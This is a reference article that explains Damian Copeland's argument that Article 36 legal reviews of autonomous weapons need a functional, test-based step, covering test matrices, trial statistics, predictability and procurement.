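# Damian Copeland on testing, evaluation and certification in the legal review of AI-enabled weapons

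## Why Copeland thinks the usual weapons review is not enough

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. A 1977 treaty obliges most states to check whether they could lawfully use a new weapon before it reaches their forces. Lawyers call this check a weapons review, a legal review or, after the treaty article that requires it, an Article 36 review. The established method suits rifles, shells and bombs, but it is less suited to an autonomous weapon system (AWS), which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Damian Copeland, an Australian military lawyer, argues that the established method cannot settle whether an AWS is lawful, and that the reviewer also needs test data showing how the weapon's software performs the tasks that the law regulates.

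Copeland joined the Australian Army Legal Corps in 2006 and completed reviews of a range of new weapons for the Australian Defence Force, according to *Damian Copeland*, an Australian National University profile from his time as a doctoral student there. By March 2024 he was a colonel and the force's Director of Operations and International Law. In 2025 he was speaking for Lawful by Design, a project of the advisory firm Article 36 Legal that presses arms makers to treat legal requirements as design requirements. Australian Defence Magazine's report on the project mentioned no current military post. He makes his case at length in his 2023 thesis, *The Article 36 legal review of weapons enhanced by AI (autonomous weapons)*, and in a book, *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The book was launched in November 2024 at a webinar that the podcast Law and the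 Future of War released as an episode, though one library catalogue dates the book 2025. Much of his other work is co-written. The University of Queensland lists a 2017 article with Luke Reynolds, a 2021 chapter with Alec Tattersall, three short pieces with Lauren Sanders, and a 2022 journal article with Sanders and Rain Liivoja.

### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies to the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of new weapons and new means and methods of warfare. For each one, the state must "determine whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or by any other international law that applies to that state. The treaty does not define weapons, means or methods of warfare. Tattersall and Copeland's *Reviewing Autonomous Cyber Capabilities* (2021)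 offers working definitions in which a weapon is an instrument that someone designs or uses to cause harm, means of warfare include the platforms and equipment that make an attack possible, and a method is how forces use them.

States that conduct reviews mostly take "all circumstances" to mean a weapon's normal or expected use, in the tasks and conditions for which they intend it. A literal reading would make the inquiry endless. The treaty's drafters recorded in 1975 that a state need not foresee every misuse, since people can misuse almost any weapon.

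Tattersall and Copeland counted 174 states bound by Article 36. The United States, which is not among them, reviews weapons as a matter of policy but denies that the article reflects customary law, which binds states through general practice rather than treaty. Israel, also outside the Protocol, praises reviews but does not accept a duty to conduct them. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, finds a narrower duty for such states in their general obligation "to respect and to ensure respect" for IHL, because a state cannot keep unlawful weapons off the battlefield if it never checks them. That duty applies only before fielding and only to IHL. Sanders and Copeland, in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), go further and hold that every state must review its new weapons. Yet fewer than 20 countries do so, according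 to a 2019 estimate that Buchan repeats.

The law also does not prescribe a method. During the drafting, some states proposed an international mechanism to assess new weapons, as Articles of War's *CyCon 2025 Series* recounts, but the idea found little support and Article 36 left each state to review its own weapons. States therefore choose their own definitions, standards and procedures, and usually keep the results secret. What Copeland calls the traditional review is thus a reconstruction, based on the practice of the few states that have described their reviews and on a 2006 guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL.

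### The traditional review in four steps

Copeland sets out the steps in his contribution to Articles of War's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024). Sanders and Copeland's 2020 example of a heavy machine gun operated by a soldier shows what the steps involve.

1. The reviewer decides whether the item counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare under the state's own definition. The gun plainly does. In the 2020 version the reviewer also identifies its normal or expected use here.
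2. The reviewer looks for any treaty or customary rule, binding on that state, that bans or restricts this particular kind of weapon. A gun firing chemical rounds would fail.
3. The reviewer applies the general prohibitions on weapon effects, which rule out superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering and indiscriminate effects. This mostly concerns the ammunition and the wounds it causes.
4. The state may add limits of its own policy. Sanders and Copeland also place here the Martens clause, a treaty formula that keeps people under the protection of humanity and public conscience where no specific rule exists.

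The reviewer can then recommend one of three findings on the weapon's use: unlawful, lawful with restrictions, or lawful. Incendiary weapons, for example, call for restrictions because, on Buchan's reading, the rule against unnecessary suffering prohibits using them on people but not on structures or empty vehicles.

The usual weapons review leaves the question of whether the soldier will shoot at the right people to the targeting rules. Distinction requires attackers to direct their fire only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions require attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit that harm. These rules apply to particular attacks, for which commanders and users are responsible.

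### From the soldier to the software

The traditional reviewer can leave out the targeting rules because, as Sanders and Copeland explain, the reviewer presumes that the weapon's human operator will obey the law. States train their forces in IHL, give commanders legal advisers and can prosecute offenders, so a lawyer reviewing a gun need not predict each use of it.

If the same gun is fixed to a system that defends itself autonomously, the barrel, the ammunition and the wounds don't change, so the four steps give the same answers. But software now has to distinguish an attacker from a passing farmer or a soldier with raised hands. Sanders and Copeland conclude that the reviewer must examine in detail the rules that could be skipped when a soldier operated the gun. These include constant care for civilians, the ban on denying quarter (refusing to spare those who surrender) and the protection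 of fighters who are out of action.

Tattersall and Copeland argue that once a system carries out decisions that humans used to make at the time of targeting, its autonomy "effectively negates the presumption of lawful use". They contrast an "instrument" review, which covers the weapon and its effects, with a "use" review, in which the reviewer asks whether the system can apply targeting law in its normal or expected use. They are writing about cyber weapons, but their reasoning does not depend on the weapons being cyber weapons. They add that the reviewer judges whether the system is capable of lawful use, and cannot determine in advance whether an actual attack will be lawful.

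Copeland calls the added step a functional review. It has eight elements and covers only functions that the targeting rules regulate, so it would normally exclude software that only steers a vehicle. Copeland concludes in the thesis that without a step like this, the traditional process is "insufficient" to determine whether an AWS is lawful.

The wording of Article 36 supports Copeland's argument more than state practice does. It requires reviewers to look for prohibitions in the Protocol, which contains the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Nothing in the article excludes those rules. Reviewers left them out because they could presume that the user would obey the law, but they can't presume that when no user picks the target. In his Articles of War piece, Copeland writes that a review of an AWS "must" analyse compliance with the targeting rules, but that states "may"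 adopt his functional step.

### Do the targeting rules belong in the review?

A critic can accept all of this about software and still reject the conclusion by arguing that the targeting rules bind people. Article 57 of the Protocol places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and guns do not plan or decide. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a December 2025 article, similarly argues that distinction regulates uses of weapons, not the weapons themselves. Suppose a commander sends autonomous anti-tank weapons into an area where civilians are driving heavy construction vehicles, and the weapons hit some of those vehicles by mistake. According to the article, this does not make the weapon unlawful. Even the attack may be lawful, since much depends on the risk to civilians, the available alternatives and the importance of the enemy armour. Eric Talbot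 Jensen, writing in the same volume as Tattersall and Copeland, likewise held that Article 57 keeps autonomous weapons within the law because it binds everyone who plans or decides on an attack. He thought the general standard of review was sufficient, as long as states keep collecting data and checking compliance.

In *Holding Autonomy to Account* (2021), published in Articles of War, Copeland and Sanders call it axiomatic that machines are not legal entities with duties under IHL. But they argue that when a machine's function triggers an IHL obligation, its design must include criteria for meeting that obligation, and the state must test those criteria against a standard set beforehand. Passing the review shows only that the state can field the weapon consistently with IHL. Commanders who rely on an autonomous function must still do what is reasonable and feasible, so they need to understand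 what the system can and cannot do. Tattersall and Copeland add that autonomy moves the human decision earlier, from the moment of firing to the moment of release.

This is a good reply, and the opposing article partly supports it. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* relies on a rule from a war crimes trial after the Second World War, under which courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they decided. The commander of an autonomous gun commits to its choices before any target has appeared, when much of the available information comes from testing. The article also defends anti-tank weapons on the condition that they are reliable, and accepts that "combatants (or combat systems)" must be able to recognise a surrender, so somebody has to check both the reliability and the ability to recognise surrender.

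The reply shows that commanders need test results, but not that the Article 36 reviewer must be the person who demands them. Ordinary acceptance trials and an accurate operating manual might be enough. But the treaty text again supports Copeland, because a state must determine before adopting a weapon whether its use would be unlawful in "some" circumstances, and it can hardly do that for a self-aiming gun without examining how the gun aims.

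Buchan disagrees with Copeland about who applies the targeting rules, but hardly at all about the evidence needed. Buchan leaves those rules mainly to commanders, who know the battlefield, but wants reviewers to attach conditions where a weapon makes the rules harder to follow. In Buchan's example, tests show that an autonomous vehicle with a mounted machine gun tells combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer would give commanders a checklist so that they deploy the vehicle only where it works. Writing that checklist requires the performance data that Copeland asks for.

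### The testing terms

That evidence comes largely from engineers, and their terms have distinct meanings. *Test and evaluation* means running trials of a system and judging its performance from the results. For example, a crew fires the machine gun for days in dust and rain, and analysts decide whether it jams too often. *Verification* checks whether a system meets its specification. If the contract requires the autonomous gun to detect a standing person at 400 metres, testers have people stand at that distance and check whether the gun detects them. *Validation* checks whether the system does what its users need in its intended setting. The gun could pass verification but fail validation because the unit has to guard a depot beside a market, where detecting people does not help much in finding the attackers among them.

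*Reliability* is how consistently a system performs a task to a stated standard under stated conditions. For a bomb, that can be the share of trials in which it detonates as intended. Tattersall and Copeland cite a US Defense Science Board estimate of 95 to 99 percent for typical conventional munitions. *Predictability* is how well people can foresee what a system will do, including in untested conditions. An autonomous gun may be reliable on a clear range, picking the right silhouettes almost every time, while its makers have little idea what it will do in fog. Tattersall and Copeland note that engineers sometimes use "predictability" more narrowly, to mean a system's ability to perform as it did in testing, which is close to reliability.

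*Certification* is a formal decision that armed forces may use a system for stated tasks in stated conditions. A navy might certify an anti-ship missile for the open ocean but not for crowded harbours. Australian Defence Magazine reported in 2025 that arms companies cannot obtain a formal certificate of IHL compliance. The duty to review a weapon falls on the state, not its manufacturer.

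## What the review must test, and to what standard

Copeland's functional review examines a weapon's software one targeting function at a time. The reviewer can do this before the traditional steps or, when an existing weapon gains AI, after them. In his 2024 piece for Articles of War, Copeland lists eight elements and leaves each state free to design its own process around them. The autonomous machine gun that guards a depot beside a market is again the example here.

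### The eight elements

The reviewer first identifies the IHL rules that govern the function. A military lawyer can do most of this from the treaties, once an engineer has explained which component does what. When the gun selects a person to shoot, the rules on distinction, surrender and precautions apply. Sanders and Copeland argue that harmless parts, such as the communications system, matter to the review only where they enable or restrict the autonomous function. The gun's radio link does this if a soldier relies on it to stop the gun.

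The second element is the standard of compliance, or how well the gun must perform the function for its use to be lawful. Lawyers and policy officials have to set this standard because no treaty gives a figure. The third is the operational context, which the units that will use the weapon know best. They can describe the market's opening hours, the approach roads, the dust, and how the enemy has attacked depots before. Copeland and Sanders wrote in Articles of War in 2021 that the standard may depend on the legal risk, the complexity of the environment and people's ability to keep lines of responsibility intact. The reviewer examines all of these after setting the standard, and so will have to move back and forth in the list.

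Copeland divides the evidence into technical, functional and performance data. For the gun, technical data would cover the sensors, the type of model that classifies what they detect, and the model's training images. Functional data would describe what the software does with a classification, such as whether the gun fires at once, waits for confirmation from a second sensor or alerts a soldier. Performance data would record how often the gun classified people correctly in trials, and the light, distance and kind of crowd in those trials. An accuracy figure is of little use to the lawyer without those conditions, because trials held only at noon on an empty range are weak evidence of how the gun would perform in a market at dusk.

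Most of this data comes from outside the legal office. Manufacturers know how they built the system, and either they or a military test organisation run the trials. It matters who runs them. The Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues* records Sanders telling a parliamentary inquiry that the capabilities used in targeting "all need to have independent assurance" before forces rely on them. *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts from eight states discussed the role of industry, and the need for reviewers from several disciplines, at a meeting Copeland chaired in Sydney in April 2024. Sanders and Copeland want lawyers involved while engineers are still designing and training the system. A lawyer who arrives at the end may find that nobody ran the trials the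 review depends on. For the same reason, the Lawful by Design project runs a workshop to bring government lawyers together with engineers and arms companies well before any formal review, as described in Australian Defence Magazine's *Lawful by Design Industry Workshop*. Copeland is a director of Article 36 Legal, the firm that leads the project, according to the Responsible Bytes podcast episode *Lawful by Design*.

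In the fifth element, the legal risk analysis, the reviewer compares the data with the rules, the standard and the context. Copeland gives no formula for this, but requires testers to test each function in hypothetical scenarios that match the weapon's normal or expected use, with variations in terrain, weather and the tactical situation. For the depot gun, one scenario might have two armed men crossing open ground at midday. In another, one of them drops his rifle and raises his hands behind a parked truck at dusk. The reviewer works out which mistakes the gun is likely to make in each scenario, and which rule each would break. The legal problem here is firing at the man who has surrendered, since failing to fire at an attacker is mainly a military problem. Copeland expects that such tests may show a system performing a function lawfully in one situation but not in another.

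The risk analysis leads to the sixth element, the level of human control needed to keep the function lawful. If the gun cannot recognise a surrender at dusk, the state might require a soldier to approve each shot after sunset. Commanders and specialists in human performance would have to judge whether a soldier could do that in the few seconds available. The seventh element confirms who is responsible for each decision, and the evidence is mostly orders, job descriptions and records of who accepted which limits.

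The last element covers problems of reliability, predictability and explainability that create legal risk. Explainability is how well people can find out why a system produced a particular output. Copeland and Sanders noted in 2021 that engineers can trace the path from input to action in some neural networks but not in others. IHL obliges states to investigate suspected violations, and a state that fields an untraceable network will struggle to do so.

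### From a rule to a test

Engineers cannot test a machine against a duty to do "everything feasible" to verify a target, so Sanders and Copeland propose breaking such rules down. The reviewer picks a task that a rule governs, such as telling a civilian object from a specific military objective, and gives it a row in a matrix. The row lists the data the system needs to recognise and identify the target, and the conditions that could spoil the data: the light, anything that obscures the view, the distance from sensor to object, and whether the terrain is open or complex, as in a city. Engineers use the matrix to design and train the system. Testers later record whether the system met the standard under each set of conditions, so the lawyer can see which tasks it can lawfully perform, and where.

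Such a matrix grows quickly. Three levels of light, three of obscuration, four distances and two kinds of terrain make 72 combinations for one task and one type of target. No one will run a full set of live trials for every combination and every rule, so testers need a way to find the weak spots without doing so.

Copeland and Luke Reynolds had suggested a testing process in their 2017 article, *How to Avoid 'Summoning the Demon'*. As Sanders and Copeland describe it, testing starts with a review of the code, moves to virtual tests and ends with physical ones. Testers assess each IHL task in each scenario and repeat the assessment for different degrees of human involvement. A simulator might run the depot gun through all 72 combinations overnight, so that live trials could concentrate on those where the gun nearly failed. If testing reveals a weakness, the developers can improve the system,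 or the state can limit what it decides, for instance by programming it to require human input.

Code review works much better for some software than for others. If programmers wrote an explicit rule that the gun must never fire towards a certain building, a reviewer can read the rule and check it. But a neural network's behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers adjusted in training, and reading the code around them reveals little about whether the network confuses a shovel with a rifle. Nearly all the useful evidence about such a system has to come from virtual and physical tests, and the virtual tests are only as good as their simulation of conditions such as smoke and crowds.

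### The drone in the smoke

Sanders and Copeland's worked example is a drone that has to distinguish a military objective. It meets the required standard from 300 metres, but only from 30 metres when smoke or cloud obscures the object.

The reviewer recommends restrictions on this task, because a plain finding of "lawful" or "unlawful" would be wrong. In clear air, the drone may attack only what it has identified from 300 metres or less. In smoke or cloud, the limit falls to 30 metres.

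Someone then has to keep the drone within the limit. A commander could keep it on the ground whenever there is smoke, but smoke often appears after launch, sometimes because of the attack itself. Engineers could program the limit into the drone, which would then need to detect smoke and measure its distance from the object, and testers would have to check those functions too. Asking a person to confirm the target at close range may not work either, since a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers the last 30 metres in a second and a half. Sanders and Copeland leave the choice open, writing only that there must be "some kind of control mechanism" to deal with the difference.

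Using tests to set limits has support outside Copeland's circle. A 2019 post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called it imperative for states to adopt robust verification, testing and monitoring as part of deciding which restrictions or prohibitions to impose. Even *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* accepts that distinction limits when, where and how forces may deploy autonomous weapons. A 30-metre limit in smoke is one such restriction, and trials are needed to know where to set it.

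### How good is good enough

The example doesn't include a pass mark. The drone "meets the standard" at certain distances, but that could mean it is right nine times in ten or 999 times in a thousand.

Sanders and Copeland draw on the case of Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whom the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted over the sniping and shelling of civilians in Sarajevo. In 2020 they took from it a standard of "reasonable belief" that a person or object is a lawful target. In 2021 they wrote that the tribunal had applied a "reasonable military commander" standard to a different question, whether an attack was disproportionate. Both standards concern what a person could reasonably conclude about a particular attack, whereas testers measure the proportion of errors over many trials. A court can decide whether a general acted reasonably without working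 out how often reasonable soldiers are wrong, so the case gives reviewers a principle but not an acceptable error rate.

A single required accuracy rate would not suit every setting either. Suppose the depot gun recognises 99 percent of attackers and mistakes 1 percent of civilians for attackers. If 90 attackers and 10 civilians approach it in remote country over several months, it will select about 89 attackers and probably no civilians. If 10 attackers and 990 civilians approach it beside the market, it will select about ten of each, so half the people it selects will be civilians even though the software is the same. Copeland and Sanders reached a similar conclusion in Articles of War in 2021, writing that the standard for telling lawful from unlawful targets is likely to be higher in a complex urban environment than in a remote, uninhabited one.

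In the same piece, the two lawyers ask whether states should hold machines to human equivalence or to some standard of behaviour or performance. They treat the human level as the minimum for distinction. Before a commander can consider the system's use lawful, the state must have determined, as a matter of law, that the system has to match or exceed the reasonable belief required of a person. It is less clear whether the law demands more, and the lawyers' position on this shifted a little. In 2020 they wrote that a state might want a stricter standard for machines for ethical reasons and as policy. A year later they wrote that a state may require it "as a matter of both policy and law", although they also called the idea "fraught".

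There is a decent case for a strict standard, because a software fault is present in every copy of the gun, whereas a tired sentry who mistakes a farmer for an attacker makes one error. But a standard set far above human performance could keep out a weapon that would kill fewer civilians than the soldiers it replaces. Both arguments rely on comparing the weapon with people, and Copeland and Sanders think it "challenging, if not impossible" to determine whether a machine meets the standard expected of a human in the same situation, because armed conflict is so varied and uncertain. A state could put soldiers through the gun's simulated scenarios and count their mistakes. That would at least give it a human score to compare with the gun's, though it would leave out the fear and exhaustion that affect soldiers in combat.

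So each state sets its own standard. Copeland and Sanders accept this, writing that without internationally recognised standards, states must interpret their obligations to create new ones. According to the Parliament of Australia, the Australian Human Rights Commission, a national body independent of the military, told the parliamentary inquiry that Article 36 processes lack transparency and accountability because nothing compels a state to conduct a review or disclose the outcome. A state could therefore choose a low standard, pass its own weapon and publish nothing. Copeland and Sanders note that such a state risks deploying unlawful weapons and may have to pay compensation for the deaths and destruction they cause. That may deter some governments, but they would pay compensation only after the weapon had killed people.

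### Scoring distinction and weighing proportionality

Testers can score part of distinction, because they know whether the vehicle on the range is a tank and can count how often the software recognises it. The 2021 piece lists cues that the tribunal considered relevant in Galić: clothing, activity, age and gender for people, and movement, shape, colour and speed for objects. Sensors can pick up several of these. But a person's legal status is not always visible. A man with a rifle near the depot may be an attacker, a police officer or a shepherd guarding animals, and testers can mark the gun's response right or wrong only after a lawyer has settled the correct answer. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, a 2024 article, objects that critics treat reliability as one simple measure when they doubt that autonomous weapons can distinguish reliably. The objection applies equally to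 a government that wants to clear a weapon on a single accuracy figure.

Proportionality is harder to test, because two sensible commanders with the same facts may weigh the civilian harm differently, so testers often have no agreed answer to score against. The Human Rights Commission told the inquiry that it is "arguably impossible" for AI to comply with this rule, however the technology develops, because AI cannot understand the intrinsic value of human life. Rain Liivoja, a law professor who has written with both Copeland and Sanders, told the same inquiry that existing IHL can in principle deal with new technologies, though many rules may need fresh interpretation. The Australian parliamentary subcommittee that ran the inquiry concluded that IHL, including Article 36, is adequate. It added that the defence department will need test and evaluation frameworks to verify and validate these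 systems before they enter service.

The Commission's argument relies too heavily on what a machine understands. A system that doesn't understand human value might still reach the same verdicts as people who do, and testers could check this by comparing its verdicts with those of a panel of experienced commanders and lawyers. But a high score would show only that the system agrees with the panel, whose members would probably disagree with each other on difficult cases. The Commission is therefore close to right in practice about the weighing itself, though more because of the limits of testing than because of the nature of AI.

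Testers can check the information that goes into the weighing, such as how many people the sensors detect near a target and how well the system predicts the damage from a strike. The weighing itself can stay with a person, as Copeland's sixth element and the proposal to program in a requirement for human input both allow. A commander can also do the weighing before launch by sending the weapon somewhere with few or no civilians. A weapon that targets warships on the open ocean, for example, would mainly need to detect any civilian vessel that appears and hold fire, and testers can measure that. Copeland's method can therefore handle proportionality if the state divides the rule up this way, but it offers no good basis for clearing a weapon that decides by itself, among civilians, how much harm an attack justifies.

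### The Australian trial

The Australian Defence Force has added the functional step to its rules. Its staff already had to involve military lawyers at every formal decision point in acquiring a new weapon. A weapon also could not enter service without a legal review, according to a document that the Australian Department of Defence released under freedom of information law. Copeland reported in Articles of War in March 2024 that the force had recently revised its internal guide to these reviews. Part I of the guide contains definitions, responsibilities and an overview, and Part II takes legal officers through the traditional steps. The new Part III adds analysis, based on the functional review, for emerging technology, including autonomous weapons. Copeland wrote that the force would trial the functional step over the next 12 to 24 months, so the trial should have ended between March 2025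 and March 2026.

The Australian Department of Defence's publications since then do not make clear how the trial went. Its *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) appeared just as the longer trial period was ending. The policy requires staff to seek legal advice at the earliest opportunity when they study, develop or acquire AI for a weapon. It lists "robust Test and Evaluation" among its controls and requires AI to perform reliably "against well-defined use cases". A named official must document and accept each AI system's risks and limitations, which resembles Copeland's element on human responsibility. But the policy does not mention the functional step or the trial, and it sets no standard of compliance with the targeting rules.

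The Australian government convened a further expert meeting in Geneva in March 2025, where officials from several states presented their national review practices, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). A post in Articles of War that year announced a forthcoming set of good practices for weapons reviews that Copeland had helped to develop. He has also written about the role of Article 36 reviews in assuring military AI for Assaad, Dorsey and Renic's *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a special issue of the Australian Army Journal. A 2026 article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, observed that published Australian doctrine does not yet state what standard applies to a commander who orders a strike on an AI system's recommendation.

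## What reliability and predictability data can show

Neither Article 36 nor the targeting rules mention reliability, predictability or explainability. In Articles of War, Copeland has reviewers consider these qualities last in the functional review, and only where they raise legal risk. That order makes sense because a reviewer needs to know the rules, the setting and the amount of human control to tell whether a weakness matters legally. A sensor that fails one time in ten may be harmless if a soldier checks every target. Copeland also lets a state apply its own policy on these qualities in the functional review, and so require more than the law does.

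Reliability bears most directly on distinction. If the depot gun often mistakes civilians for attackers, the army cannot lawfully let it choose targets beside a market. The reviewer needs the gun's error rate for that task with its intended users. Nathan Wood argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that a system's reliability should be judged only for a given task and a particular user, not in general.

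Predictability matters because the state has to decide whether a weapon is lawful before anyone uses it. Netta Goussac, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and Rain Liivoja wrote in Articles of War in 2025 that a reviewer must be able to foresee a system's effects in its normal or expected use. Commanders also need to foresee those effects when they choose where and when to release the system.

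Explainability supports both reliability and predictability. An engineer who knows why the software mistook a tractor for a rocket launcher can work out where it is likely to make the same mistake again. Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, also see a more direct legal problem, which is that operators who do not know which factors a machine used to assess a person's status cannot satisfy themselves that the assessment was lawful. For some duties, acting without that reassurance may be a breach even if the assessment was correct.

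A weapon can be reliable without being predictable. Suppose a homing missile finds the right armoured vehicle in 200 out of 200 desert trials, but its makers don't know whether it recognises the vehicle or the plume of dust behind it. In a wet, green country, it might work, miss every target or attack a combine harvester. Suppose also that a torpedo attacks only when engine noise matches a recording of one class of warship. It ignores two in five of those warships, and each time it runs out of power and sinks unarmed. The torpedo is unreliable, but it fails in a known way that mainly affects the navy using it. A reviewer could reasonably clear the torpedo and restrict the missile to deserts.

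### How many trials are enough

A manufacturer might offer the reviewer a record of 59 trials without a failure. The calculation below is this reference's own illustration of what that record can show.

If the weapon fails in 5 percent of trials, its chance of passing one trial is 0.95, and its chance of passing 59 independent trials in a row is 0.95^59, or about 0.048. Because that chance is below 5 percent, 59 trials without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 percent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 percent takes 299 trials without a failure.

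Those figures are for one set of conditions. Three distances, four levels of visibility and two kinds of terrain make 24 sets, fewer than in the depot gun's matrix. If testers treat each set separately, they need 1,416 trials for the 5 percent limit and 7,176 for the 1 percent limit. These totals cover only one task and one type of target.

Testers could instead spread 59 trials across all 24 sets, but each set would get only two or three, and the result would apply only to average performance across the sets. A weapon that failed 30 percent of the time in thick smoke, at long range, in a town would have about an even chance of passing two trials in those conditions. If it passed both, the reviewer would see no failures and no reason to restrict the weapon.

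Requiring zero failures can also rule out reliable weapons. A weapon that fails on average once in a thousand trials has about a one-in-four chance of completing all 1,416 without a failure. Testers can allow one failure in each set of conditions, but they then need 93 trials per set to support the same 5 percent limit.

### What the numbers leave out

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and representative. If the software always gives the same answer to the same picture, showing it that picture 59 times amounts to one trial. Fifty-nine passes over one truck on one afternoon provide little more information. To make the trials representative, testers have to include people, vehicles, weather and clutter in roughly the proportions expected in war, and they can only estimate those proportions.

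The calculation also counts ignoring an attacker and shooting a shepherd as the same kind of failure. Lawyers need a separate count of mistakes about civilians, from trials in which civilians appear.

Small error rates also accumulate over repeated use. At a 1 percent failure rate, the chance of at least one failure in 100 encounters is 63 percent. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, raise a similar concern about Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems that propose targets to human staff. They think both could in principle meet the formal criteria of an Article 36 review, and place more of the blame on how forces used them in Gaza, where the speed and volume of target generation made it harder to comply with IHL.

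Above all, the calculation does not account for what the enemy will do. A failure rate averaged over many conditions is useful when those conditions arise by chance, as the weather does. But an enemy who learns that a drone performs badly in smoke will make smoke, and then only the failure rate in smoke matters. The enemy may also create conditions that are not in the matrix, perhaps by strapping farm machinery to a tank or painting a confusing pattern on its roof. Sari and Evans note that such attacks exploit the way machine learning recognises patterns, and would not affect a system without AI.

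Tampering can begin before the weapon is finished. Goussac and Liivoja, in *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, give the example of a model that misclassifies targets because someone manipulated its training data. Tests under normal conditions would not reveal the fault.

Testers can pay people to try to fool the system. This should expose weak spots faster than random trials, but it doesn't produce a failure rate, because the attackers deliberately pick hard cases. If they find no weak spots, the reviewer knows only that these people found none in the time they had.

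### Testing a system that nobody can explain

Some lawyers doubt that testing can show how reliable and predictable a machine learning system is. Goussac and Liivoja wrote in 2025 that without an explanation of how a system gets from input to output, it can be "difficult (if not impossible)" to assess its reliability and foresee the consequences of using it. In a later article, they add that such systems can be brittle, meaning they tend to perform worse when conditions differ from those in the training data.

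Opacity is a bigger obstacle to assessing predictability than to assessing reliability. Testers can count a system's mistakes without knowing their cause, and the 59-trial calculation is the same for a neural network as for a fuse. Predicting behaviour in untested conditions is harder. Engineers know why cold weakens a propellant, so a few firings at different temperatures let them predict its performance at temperatures in between. They have no comparable theory for predicting whether a neural network that works in rain and at dusk will also work in rain at dusk, so they have to test that combination.

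The objection is therefore strong against a weapon that will move through towns, but much weaker against one that seeks out warships on the open ocean. Sanders and Copeland would restrict a weapon wherever it cannot "predictably and reliably" comply with IHL. For an opaque system, this should mean forbidding its use in any condition that hasn't been tested. If commanders can't recognise those conditions in the field, the state should reject the weapon. Goussac and Liivoja would also keep reviews. They recommended Copeland's functional approach in a 2025 post and called reviews "essential but insufficient" in a later article.

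Better simulators seem unlikely to solve the problem soon. Assaad and Dorsey think it is almost impossible to assemble a dataset that captures every aspect of a battlefield, so they expect simulations to fall short as well. Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), also find realistic simulation particularly complex for AI and cyber systems. They want states to apply higher diligence to systems that learn, because nobody can be sure what such systems will learn.

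However, the review covers only a weapon's normal or expected use, so gaps in the simulator matter only if they affect that use. For a gun that will guard one depot, for example, the simulator needs to model just the market there accurately.

Assaad and Dorsey also write that developers and militaries have frequently sidelined testing, or deliberately cut it short, to deploy AI quickly. They disagree with some who defend this by arguing that modern AI is too complex for established test methods, and say the methods need amending but are still usable. Much of their evidence comes from reports on targeting software in Gaza, so it shows more about rushed deployment than about the limits of careful testing.

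### Engineers first, or engineers and lawyers together

In their earlier article *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, Vestner and Rossi argue that engineers should deal with the predictability problem through verification and validation, which generally come before the legal review. The lawyer would then receive a system whose behaviour the engineers had already established. Copeland instead makes predictability part of the legal review, with people from several disciplines contributing to the assessment.

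The two approaches are similar in practice. Vestner and Rossi also conclude that someone must translate the law into technical specifications, and that the technical and legal assessments then become one. Verification checks a system against its specification. If the depot gun's specification doesn't cover surrender, engineers can verify that the gun meets every line of it and still give the lawyer no evidence about surrender. A lawyer therefore has to help the engineers write the specification.

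Translating legal rules into technical specifications is difficult for both developers and legal reviewers. Kwik (2026), in *Risks to IHL Compliance*, a presentation to military law specialists in Brussels, describes developers who lack legal expertise and struggle to make abstract rules concrete. Reviewers may overlook technical factors because they do not know which ones to consider. Kwik adds that performance measures and training data depend on context. A specification written for a desert border may therefore be of little use for a port city.

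Buchan doesn't expect reviewers to be technology experts, but wants them to have a "good grasp" of the weapon, including how its developers trained it and what the test results mean. Technical experts can join the review committee or advise it. Buchan doubts that commanders in the field, even with a legal adviser, could always review an AI system properly, since they may lack both the knowledge and access to experts.

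There is still a case for keeping the stages separate. A lawyer who helped write the specification may find it hard to reject a weapon that meets it. Engineers can measure how often the gun fails in fog, but they have no authority to decide what failure rate is lawful. A state with enough staff could have one lawyer advise the developers and another review the weapon.

### Who holds the data and who checks it

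The company that built the weapon often has most of the evidence. Goussac and Liivoja write that the reviewing state may not get this evidence because of trade secrets, fear of liability, classification, or a shortage of reviewers who would understand it. Their 2025 post also mentions contracts as a barrier.

Companies may not have collected the right evidence. Sari and Evans point out that industry has no obligation to make its products comply with the law of armed conflict, another name for IHL. They fear that Britain's Ministry of Defence will have to choose between redesigning finished systems at great expense and fielding them at the risk of breaking the law. The ministry's guidance on AI, Joint Service Publication 936, has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law in the section meant to cover both, and its passages on assurance do not mention the law.

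States have the most leverage before they sign a contract. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, note that the contract determines what the supplier must deliver and prove, including its claims about test results. They want states to publish their expectations on error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and test protocols so that suppliers can design for them. A contract for the depot gun should require the record of every trial, because 59 clean trials don't show that the gun is reliable if the company discarded ten bad ones.

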